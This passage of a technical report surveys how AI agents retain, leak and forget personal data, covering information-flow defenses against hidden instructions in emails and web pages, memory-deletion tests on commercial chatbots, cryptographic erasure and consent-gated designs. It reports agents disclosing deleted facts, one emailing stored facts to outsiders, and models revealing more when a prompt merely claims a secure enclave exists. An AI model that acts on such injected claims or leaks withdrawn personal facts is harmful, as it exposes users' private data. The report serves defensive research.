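Two systems from 2025 try to limit this problem, mainly to protect agents from hidden instructions in web pages and emails. CaMeL, by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, has one model write a short program from the user's request before it sees any outside data. A second model, which can't use tools, reads the data and supplies values for the program. Software tracks where each value came from and checks a policy before every tool call. FIDES, by Manuel Costa and colleagues, labels the data an agent handles. It can also hide restricted data behind a name, so the agent can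 pass the date of birth to the clinic's form without reading it.

Both designs limit what an agent can do. CaMeL doesn't work well for a request such as "do whatever this email asks", because the steps depend on text that the first model isn't allowed to read. With FIDES, an agent that has to read a restricted file may then need special permission to write to an outsider.

Information can still leak through a program's visible behavior. If a program emails a specialist only when a test result is positive, anyone who can see that it sent an email learns the result, even if the email is blank. The time a program takes can reveal information in the same way. Preventing these leaks would require an agent to take the same visible steps at the same speed whatever the data was, which is impractical for most agents.

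A more ordinary gap is that a check may not cover free text. Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, built a check in the style of FIDES that covered only the tool-call fields that hold identifiers, such as an address or account number. A fact the user had withdrawn still appeared in free text in 92 to 100 percent of test sessions. Checking all text would have stopped more of these leaks but also blocked more legitimate messages. Even a perfect check on what the agent sends out would leave the fact in whatever the agent had already written for itself.

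### One door code, many copies

Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, give the example of a user, Alice, who tells her agent that her door code has changed to 74200. By the end of the day, the agent has summarized their conversation and saved the code in a separate note. A week later, it uses the summary to write an entry in Alice's profile. Software also stores an embedding of each text for search, and an attacker can often recover much of the text from it. If Alice is expecting a parcel, the agent may also have a plan to text the code to the courier.

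The note, summary, profile entry, embeddings and plan all remain if Alice now deletes her message. The message may also survive in last night's backup, or in parts of the database file that the software has marked as free but not yet overwritten.

Ameur and colleagues planted 71 secrets in long conversations and had a 7-billion-parameter model write memories from them. The model copied 60 of the secrets exactly into at least one memory. After the researchers deleted the original messages in the ordinary way, someone with access to all the files could still recover 70 of the secrets. They also tested mem0, an open-source memory program, with three secrets. After they deleted every matching memory, none of the remaining memories mentioned the secrets, but all three were still in mem0's files. Its history database keeps the text of deleted memories by design.

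Yao and colleagues found that deleting the stored record of a fact made no difference in sessions that were still running. The fact came out in 86 to 100 percent of sessions, with or without the deletion. Telling the agent to forget worked better at first, but at least one of six follow-up questions always recovered the fact. One of those questions was what the agent had been told to forget.

Facts can also keep influencing an agent that never mentions them. In another test, a user told the agent to avoid a company and later withdrew that preference. The agent then chose between that company and a similar one. An agent that was never told the preference avoided the company 32 percent of the time. After the stored record was deleted, the agent still avoided the company every time. It continued to do so when the researchers removed the exact wording from the whole session, because the agent's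 own notes expressed the preference in other words. The agent never gave the preference as its reason, so a search of its replies would not have revealed the influence.

### Emptying the memory of five products

In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested deletion in five commercial products, using free accounts, in June and July 2026. They invented two people with 83 personal facts each and mentioned the facts in ordinary chats. They then asked about every fact under three conditions: with all memory on, after deleting the chat history, and after also deleting the saved memories and waiting 48 hours.

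On average, direct questions drew out the right fact 27.5 percent of the time with everything on and 23.8 percent with only saved memories left. After complete deletion, they still did so roughly 13 percent of the time. The table gives results by product for facts mentioned in ordinary chats. The second column shows the share of facts each product revealed at least once while it still had its saved memories, and the last two show how often direct questions succeeded.

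| Product | Facts stored | Facts visible in the memory settings | Saved memories only | After complete deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80.7% | 39.8% | 35.0% | 26.7% |
| Replika | about 59% | 38.6% | about 26% | 13.4% |
| Copilot | 39.8% | 0% | 24.8% | 23.8% |
| Gemini | 33.7% | 0% | 10.3% | 0% |
| Claude | 31.3% | 25.3% | 10.1% | 0.6% |

Users could not have found everything they might have wanted to delete, because the settings pages listed far fewer facts than the products had stored. Jarin and colleagues also pasted in documents containing phrases like "remember this", as a forwarded email might. This raised the share of facts Copilot stored from 39.8 to 65.1 percent. After complete deletion in these accounts, direct questions still succeeded 28.3 percent of the time with ChatGPT, 7.9 percent with Gemini and 5.0 percent with Claude.

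The exact percentages deserve some caution. Facts such as a person's relationship status are easy to guess, and the results don't include a new account that had never been given them, which would show how many correct answers were lucky guesses. Copilot's rate after deletion was 23.8 percent for ordinary chats and 1.9 percent for pasted documents, a difference nobody has explained. Gemini's instructions described an option to delete all memories, but Gemini didn't offer it, so the researchers could only delete its chats. And 48 hours is shorter than the 30 days some providers allow themselves for deletion.

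Luck can't explain all of it, though. Two days after its user had deleted everything, ChatGPT still gave details such as a diagnosis of ulcerative colitis and the approval of a work visa. The chatbot was still using the deleted facts, whatever was happening on the company's servers.

Stored facts can also reach other people. Gemini was the only one of the five that would send an email on its own in these tests. When given prompts meant to draw out the facts, it disclosed the requested fact to an outside recipient 31.9 percent of the time, and it disclosed 59 of the 83 facts at least once.

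### Destroying one key

With cryptographic erasure, a system can delete data without finding every copy. It stores the data only in encrypted form and destroys the key when someone asks for deletion, which makes the copies in old backups unreadable too. But if every memory has its own key, destroying the key to Alice's message leaves the summary readable. In Ameur and colleagues' test, 67 of the 71 secrets were still exposed after this kind of erasure.

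Their system, Linera, computes the key to each memory from the keys to everything the model had in its context when it wrote that memory:

    key(summary) = hash(key(message 1), key(message 2), ..., the summary's own secret)

If the system can no longer compute the key to message 1, it can't compute the key to the summary either, or to the profile entry based on the summary.

The system must be able to delete one message's key while keeping the others. Linera derives all the keys from a single master secret, which generates two secrets. Each of those generates two more, and so on for 32 levels, down to one key per message. To forget a message, the system discards the master secret and keeps only the 32 secrets that branch off the path to that message's key. From these it can still compute every key except that message's.

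With Linera, the attacker recovered none of the 71 secrets. But the system also erases memories unrelated to the secret, because the message containing it was in the model's context when the model wrote them. If a memory draws on f messages and users delete a random share p of all messages, it survives with probability (1 − p)^f. At p = 1 percent, a memory based on 4 messages has a 96 percent chance of surviving, and one based on 180 has a 16 percent chance.

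In the test, each memory drew on about 180 messages on average, partly because the model read its old summaries while writing new ones. Deleting 1 percent of the messages erased 73 percent of the memories. When the model wrote memories from four messages at a time, the loss fell to 3.8 percent, and the agent also answered questions better. In both designs, rewriting the lost memories from the surviving messages restored the quality of the agent's answers.

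Linera's guarantee doesn't cover a second message in which Alice repeated the code, anything copied out of the system before her request, or the weights of a model trained on her chats, which would need unlearning. It also assumes that nobody copied the master secret beforehand. A company can't prove that it destroyed every copy of a key, just as it can't for a file, so Ameur and colleagues go too far when they write that an operator can show that "no key exists, anywhere" for the deleted data. Linera still makes honest deletion much easier, because the operator has to control only about a kilobyte of secrets per deletion, and these can stay inside a tamper-resistant chip.

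### Replaying the session

While Alice's agent is running, the door code is also in its context and its key-value cache. Yao and colleagues propose execution-state unlearning, which is meant to put the agent in the state it would have reached if it had never received the code.

Suppose a session has had 50 steps and Alice gave the code at step 41. The first 40 steps would be the same if she had never given it. Each token attends only to earlier ones, so the cache for those steps contains nothing about the code. The system can therefore keep that part of the cache, discard the rest, and repeat steps 41 to 50 with the code removed. In general, if the fact arrived at step τ of T, the system repeats T − τ + 1 steps. Yao and colleagues prove that no exact method can always repeat fewer steps without knowing exactly which later results the fact influenced.

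Cutting only the cache entries for the code doesn't work, because the model attended to the code when it computed later entries. In one set of tests, the fact still leaked in 93 percent of sessions after such a cut. With replay, it never leaked, and the agent's choices matched those of an agent that had never seen it. Replay took about a ninth as much recomputation as restarting the whole session. The researchers tested only models of 7 or 8 billion parameters in fairly short sessions, but the proof doesn't depend on size.

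Replay depends on reproducing everything else that happened. The system needs a record of all the inputs, and that record contains the code until someone erases it, so replay works best alongside a method like Linera. Tools also have to return what they would have returned if the agent had never received the code. What people would have done is harder to reproduce. If Alice wrote "use the same code for the garage" at step 45, the repeated session would contain a request she would never have made. And if the agent has already texted the code to the courier, replay can remove it from the agent but not from the courier's phone.

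## Can a system look at information first and ask permission afterwards?

Alice chose to tell her agent the door code, but some systems have to read information before anyone has agreed to its use, because that is the only way to find out whether they are allowed to use it. In a consent-gated design, a system must have permission before it keeps or uses information, but it might have to read the information first.

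An investor, for example, can't judge an invention without learning how it works. A gym might open its door automatically for members who have agreed to face recognition, but its camera has to examine every face to find those members. A smart speaker should start recording only when someone says its wake word, such as "Alexa", but it has to process everything people say nearby to detect that word.

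The inventor and the investor both want the inspection, but people walking past the gym or visiting the speaker's owner usually gain nothing from being inspected and may not know it is happening.

### Arrow's disclosure paradox

The economist Kenneth Arrow described the investor's problem in 1962. Buyers don't know what information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it. A seller who expects this says nothing, so a deal that would have helped both sides never happens.

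The law solves only part of this problem. A patent requires the inventor to publish the invention. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) lets the inventor sue, but only after discovering the misuse and gathering evidence of it.

An inventor could also use a zero-knowledge proof to show that an invention has some property without revealing how it works. Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) point out in *NDAI* that the buyer must then know which properties to ask about. For example, someone shopping for a forklift might pay for a product proven to lift 10,000 pounds on very little fuel, and receive an elephant. Learning a single property can also be valuable in itself. During the Second World War, learning that someone had achieved a controlled nuclear chain reaction would have saved a rival program from many dead ends.

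In one proposed solution, the inventor and the investor each instruct an AI agent, and both agents run inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). The inventor's agent explains the invention in full, and the investor's agent makes an offer. If both accept, the program releases the invention to the investor and the payment to the inventor. If either declines, it deletes everything, and the investor learns only that there was no deal.

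### The price of an invention

The paper models this as a game. An invention is worth ω with the investor's backing, and the inventor could earn a fraction α₀ of ω without that backing. The inventor knows ω, but the investor knows only that it is equally likely to be anything between zero and some maximum.

Suppose the maximum is $10 million, this invention is worth $8 million, and α₀ is 0.2. If the inventor explains the invention to the investor directly, the investor can take it without paying. The inventor therefore reveals nothing and earns $1.6 million alone, while the investor earns nothing.

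With secure agents, the inventor can reveal everything. The agents split the gain from working together equally, which gives the inventor a share θ of the total:

    θ = (1 + α₀) / 2 = 0.6
    price = θ × ω = 0.6 × $8 million = $4.8 million

The investor pays $4.8 million for something worth $8 million, a gain of $3.2 million. The inventor also ends up $3.2 million better off. Stephenson and colleagues show that full disclosure at this price is the equilibrium if the agents follow their instructions and the TEE is secure enough.

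They also consider agents that make mistakes. Suppose the investor's agent tries to offer $4.8 million but misses by a random amount, equally likely to be too low or too high. The inventor's agent rejects anything under $4.8 million. To limit overpayment, the investor caps its agent's budget at $6 million, the correct price for the most valuable possible invention. Averaged across all possible inventions, the investor would lose money once errors could exceed $6 million, compared with $4 million without the cap.

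The paper calls the arrangement surprisingly robust, but errors still cause half of all deals to fail. Half of the errors are underpayments, and a deal fails even if the offer is only a dollar short. An offer of $4.7 million would have left the inventor far better off than working alone. A more flexible agent would save many of these deals, though investors might respond by offering less.

A TEE can also fail, so the paper estimates how valuable a secret it could protect. The inventor splits the secret among five TEE providers, any three of which could reconstruct it. If three of them conspire, the paper assumes a 4.4 percent chance that someone catches them, which would cost each one $7.5 billion in lost business. Conspiring doesn't pay as long as

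    0.956 × value / 3 ≤ 0.044 × $7.5 billion

which holds for secrets worth up to about $1 billion. The paper admits that its assumptions are somewhat ad hoc, and the result depends heavily on them. The 4.4 percent assumes that larger conspiracies are much easier to catch. If the chance of catching each provider is instead an independent 0.5 percent, the limit falls to about $340 million. The calculation also covers only one secret, whereas providers who broke the system could steal every secret in it.

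### Convincing the agent that it is safe

The inventor's agent will reveal the invention only if it believes the other side can't take it. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) tested ten models in this role, with ten inventions and a simulated attestation. Another model scored how much each agent revealed, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything.

| What the agent was told | Average disclosure |
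|---|---|
| There is no TEE | 0.30 |
| There is a TEE | 0.45 |
| There is a TEE, and its attestation passed | 0.47 |
| There is a TEE, but its attestation failed | 0.09 |

All ten models revealed less when the attestation failed than when they were only told there was a TEE. A successful attestation had mixed effects. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while three models revealed less than they had with no attestation.

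The rise from 0.30 to 0.45 is the most worrying result, because a dishonest buyer can easily write "you are in a TEE" in a prompt. It would be safer for ordinary software to make this decision instead of the model. The software can check the attestation and give the agent the secret only if the check passes, much as solstone's program does before it sends anything from a customer's journal.

### Buying, reading and forgetting

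*Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) applies the same principle to a simulated market for passages from 725 research papers about language models. A buyer's agent posts a question, and sellers' agents reply with complete passages and prices. The buyer's agent reads the passages, pays for the ones it wants and erases the rest.

Reading before buying improved the agents' choices. When GPT-4 could read the passages first, it bought only the best one about 17 percentage points more often than when it could see just the paper and section titles. In the full market, Llama 2 70B agents also gave better answers for the same money when they could read first, especially when they spent more. These models are old. The forgetting was also an assumption of the experiment, since the market's own software controlled the agents' memory.

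Even after perfect erasure, an agent's purchases can reveal something about the passages it rejected, because what it buys depends partly on what it rejects. If it may buy up to three of 50 passages, it can make 20,876 different purchases, including none, so its choice can reveal at most about 14 bits of information about the passages it didn't buy.

Inspection also doesn't protect a buyer from half-truths. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, give an example that works like this. A buyer thinks an event has a 10 percent chance of happening. The seller knows one fact that would raise this to 40 percent, and a second that would bring it back down to 20. If the seller's pay depends on how much the information seems to improve the buyer's forecast, the first fact alone earns twice as much as both together:

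    first fact only:  log₂(0.4 / 0.1) = 2
    both facts:       log₂(0.2 / 0.1) = 1

The seller therefore doesn't mention the second fact. In the paper's solution, the buyer's agent can also buy information about the offers, such as a fact-check. The agent must keep whatever it buys until the final decision. In another example, an agent learns that raw legumes are toxic and that boiling removes the toxins. If it forgets the second fact after using it to decide what to buy, it will avoid legumes altogether.

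### Who benefits from forgetting

A business can sometimes earn more by forgetting. In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) imagine a pill that erases chosen memories, and study games where players can see each other take it. In one game, a customer visits a shop on two days, and the product is worth the same amount to them each day, somewhere from $0 to $10.

A shop that remembers its customers charges $3 on the first day. If the customer buys, it charges $6 on the second day, and otherwise it charges $3 again. Customers see this coming, so only those who value the product at $6 or more buy on the first day. A shop that forgets charges $5 on both days. The average revenue per customer is

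    remembers:  0.4 × ($3 + $6) + 0.3 × $3 = $4.50
    forgets:    0.5 × ($5 + $5) = $5.00

The shop gains only if customers believe it forgets, which is why the players in these games see each other take the pill. A real shop could keep a secret customer list, so it would need something like attestation to earn the extra 50 cents.

Forgetting can also make a system less efficient. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that looks for blood donors and must forget everyone who turns out to be unsuitable. The paper's test problems resemble a game of Battleship in which the player remembers hits but forgets misses. If only one person in a group of ten is suitable and the system picks people at random, it needs 5.5 tries on average when it remembers whom it has rejected and 10 when it forgets. A system that forgets may also ask the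 same unsuitable person about their medical history several times. Finding the best strategy for such problems is NP-hard, so no known method can solve all large cases quickly, but the researchers found approximate methods that worked well.

### How much an answer can reveal

Even if a system forgets everything it reads, its answers can reveal some of that information. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit on average, but a series of answers can reveal more, especially if each question can depend on the previous answers.

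Suppose the price in the lawyer's merger agreement is below about $1.05 billion and the rival bidder can ask whether it is above any chosen figure. The rival starts in the middle of the range and halves what remains with each question. Ten answers narrow the price to a range of about $1 million. Twenty answers can distinguish 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possibilities, which is enough to find the price to the nearest thousand dollars. In general, n answers with k options each reveal at most

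    n × log₂ k bits

A service can therefore limit the leak by allowing few questions and few possible answers to each. The limit on questions has to apply to each secret rather than each user, or twenty people could ask one question each and combine the answers.

A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit on average, but an unlikely answer can reveal much more. If the rival asks whether the price is exactly $612,340,000, it learns the price from a "yes" and almost nothing from a "no".

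The calculation also has to count everything the other side can observe. In the sale of the invention, if the investor's agent can end the negotiation at any of 1,024 seconds (about 17 minutes), it can send ten bits through its choice of when to say "no deal". The program should therefore announce every failed negotiation at the same fixed time. The length of a message can also reveal information. *TrustedARI* (2026), a system for passing agents' requests to other services, uses a public template that fixes the length of each field and pads shorter entries.

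Free text is much harder to control. If a model chooses each token from 128,000 options, a 300-token reply could carry up to about 5,100 bits, enough to state the purchase price 250 times. Text can also reveal information when no one intends it to. In *When Agents Shop for You* (2026), shopping agents received descriptions of customers that mentioned no dollar amounts. A program that read only the agents' conversations with sellers could still estimate what the customers were willing to pay, and its estimates rose almost exactly one-for-one with the true amounts. The experiment used 60 trials in each condition, so a single conversation may reveal less. The paper argues that telling the agents to protect privacy can't fix this, because the clues come from their efforts to find what suits the customer.

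### Faces and number plates that police delete at once

Police in South Wales used face recognition at about 50 public events between 2017 and 2019. Cameras scanned faces in the crowd, and software turned each face into measurements and compared them with a watchlist, usually of 400 to 800 people. If the software found no match, it deleted the measurements immediately, and no officer saw them. The force may have scanned around 500,000 faces in 2017 and 2018, almost all belonging to people it had no interest in.

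However, the police kept the ordinary video from the same cameras for 31 days. Anyone with the video could have recreated the measurements, so deleting them achieved less than it seemed to.

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, took the force to court. In 2019 the High Court decided that capturing and processing someone's facial measurements, even for a moment, interferes with the right to respect for private life. But it ruled against Bridges because it found the interference justified.

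Bridges won on appeal in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), where the Court of Appeal declared that the way South Wales Police had used face recognition was not in accordance with the law. The court objected mainly to how much the police could decide for themselves. Their policies allowed them to put anyone on a watchlist for "intelligence" purposes and set no clear limits on where they could use the cameras.

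The judges also found that the police had not done enough to check the software for racial or sex bias. The police knew whom the software had flagged, but because data had been deleted, they didn't know the makeup of the whole crowd it had scanned, so they couldn't work out whether it made more mistakes with some groups than others.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court changed its mind about whether instant deletion avoids interfering with people's rights. In 2008, it ruled that checking a number plate against a police list by camera doesn't interfere with the driver's rights if the system finds no match and immediately deletes the plate without a trace. In December 2018, in a case about Bavaria, it decided that such a check interferes with every driver's rights even in that case. The court reasoned that the state is deliberately checking each driver and lets them continue undisturbed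 only if it finds nothing against them. Police may still carry out such checks if the purpose is important enough.

A system that meets this report's definitions of no retention and no use can therefore still need a legal justification for looking. These rulings concern the police, but private companies face similar problems. In 2021, Spain's data protection regulator fined the supermarket chain Mercadona about €2.5 million for comparing customers' faces with a list of people whom courts had banned from its shops, even though the system deleted other customers' data within a fraction of a second. The gym's camera could create the same problem with people who aren't members.

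### Speakers that wake up by mistake

A smart speaker normally keeps a few seconds of sound in temporary memory and constantly overwrites it. A small program on the device scores how closely the latest sound resembles the wake word. This transient processing continues until the score is high enough, and the speaker then starts sending sound to the company's servers.

The program makes this decision so often that even a very accurate one will make mistakes. If it checks ten times a second for 16 hours a day, it makes 576,000 decisions daily. An error rate of one in a million would cause about 210 accidental recordings a year. In 2020, Daniel Dubois and colleagues played 134 hours of television near several popular smart speakers and observed up to about one false activation an hour.

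When a voice assistant activates by mistake, a recording of a private conversation looks to the system like any other request. In 2019, the Belgian broadcaster VRT obtained more than 1,000 recordings that Google's contractors had been reviewing and found that 153 began without a wake word. The same year, The Guardian reported that Apple's contractors regularly heard medical details and other private conversations that Siri had recorded by accident. Apple apologized and stopped keeping the audio by default, but said it would continue to use computer-generated transcripts.

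Apple later agreed to pay $95 million to settle a lawsuit over accidental Siri recordings, and in January 2026 Google agreed to pay $68 million in a similar case. Both denied wrongdoing, so the settlements don't establish that the recordings were illegal. In 2023, Amazon agreed to pay $25 million over children's recordings. US regulators alleged, among other things, that it had kept transcripts after parents asked it to delete their children's data.

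A company can also change how a speaker works after selling it. In March 2025, Amazon removed a setting that had let owners of some Echo speakers keep their recordings from going to its servers.

### Requirements for a consent-gated design

These cases suggest five requirements. The system should give a narrow output, and it should keep no lasting state without permission. Outsiders should be able to verify its code through attestation. The system should treat any error or doubt as a refusal. It should wait for consent before making any derived record, such as a stored transcript or set of facial measurements. The table applies each requirement to the three examples.

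| Requirement | Invention for sale | Gym camera | Smart speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow output | "No deal", always at the same time | The door opens or stays shut | Recording starts or doesn't |
| No lasting state | Erase both agents' contexts and caches | Erase the video as well as the measurements | Overwrite the sound within seconds |
| Attested code | Both sides can check it first | Passers-by have to rely on an auditor | The owner could check, but guests can't |
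| Refusal as the default | A crash or delay means no deal | An unclear match means the door stays shut | An unclear sound means no recording |
| Consent before any derived record | No notes or summaries before the sale | No profiles of unknown visitors | No transcript until the device confirms the wake word |

The sale comes closest to meeting all five. Both sides agree to the inspection, and they can check the software beforehand if someone has audited it and the hardware is secure. An auditor could also test whether the inspection leaves any lasting state by comparing an agent that has turned down an invention with one that never saw it.

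Without any change to its attested program, the gym's camera could search for debtors or journalists if someone gave it a different list of faces. So the attestation also has to cover the list, or a public log has to record every change to it. Either measure would also address part of the Court of Appeal's concern about who ends up on a watchlist.

The list should contain only people who have agreed. To keep a list of people who have refused, the gym would have to store their facial measurements to recognize them. Without such a list, the camera can't recognize people who have already refused, so it will examine the same passers-by every day.

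The gym can avoid most of this by asking first. If members tap a card at the door, the camera can stay off until then and compare one face with the measurements of one person who has agreed, instead of searching a crowd for members.

A button on the speaker would do the same job, but many people use a speaker because their hands are busy. A stricter second check on the device, before any sound leaves it, would reduce accidental recordings but also make the speaker fail to respond to its owner more often. Even a speaker that never activates by mistake will record a guest who is talking when the owner says the wake word.
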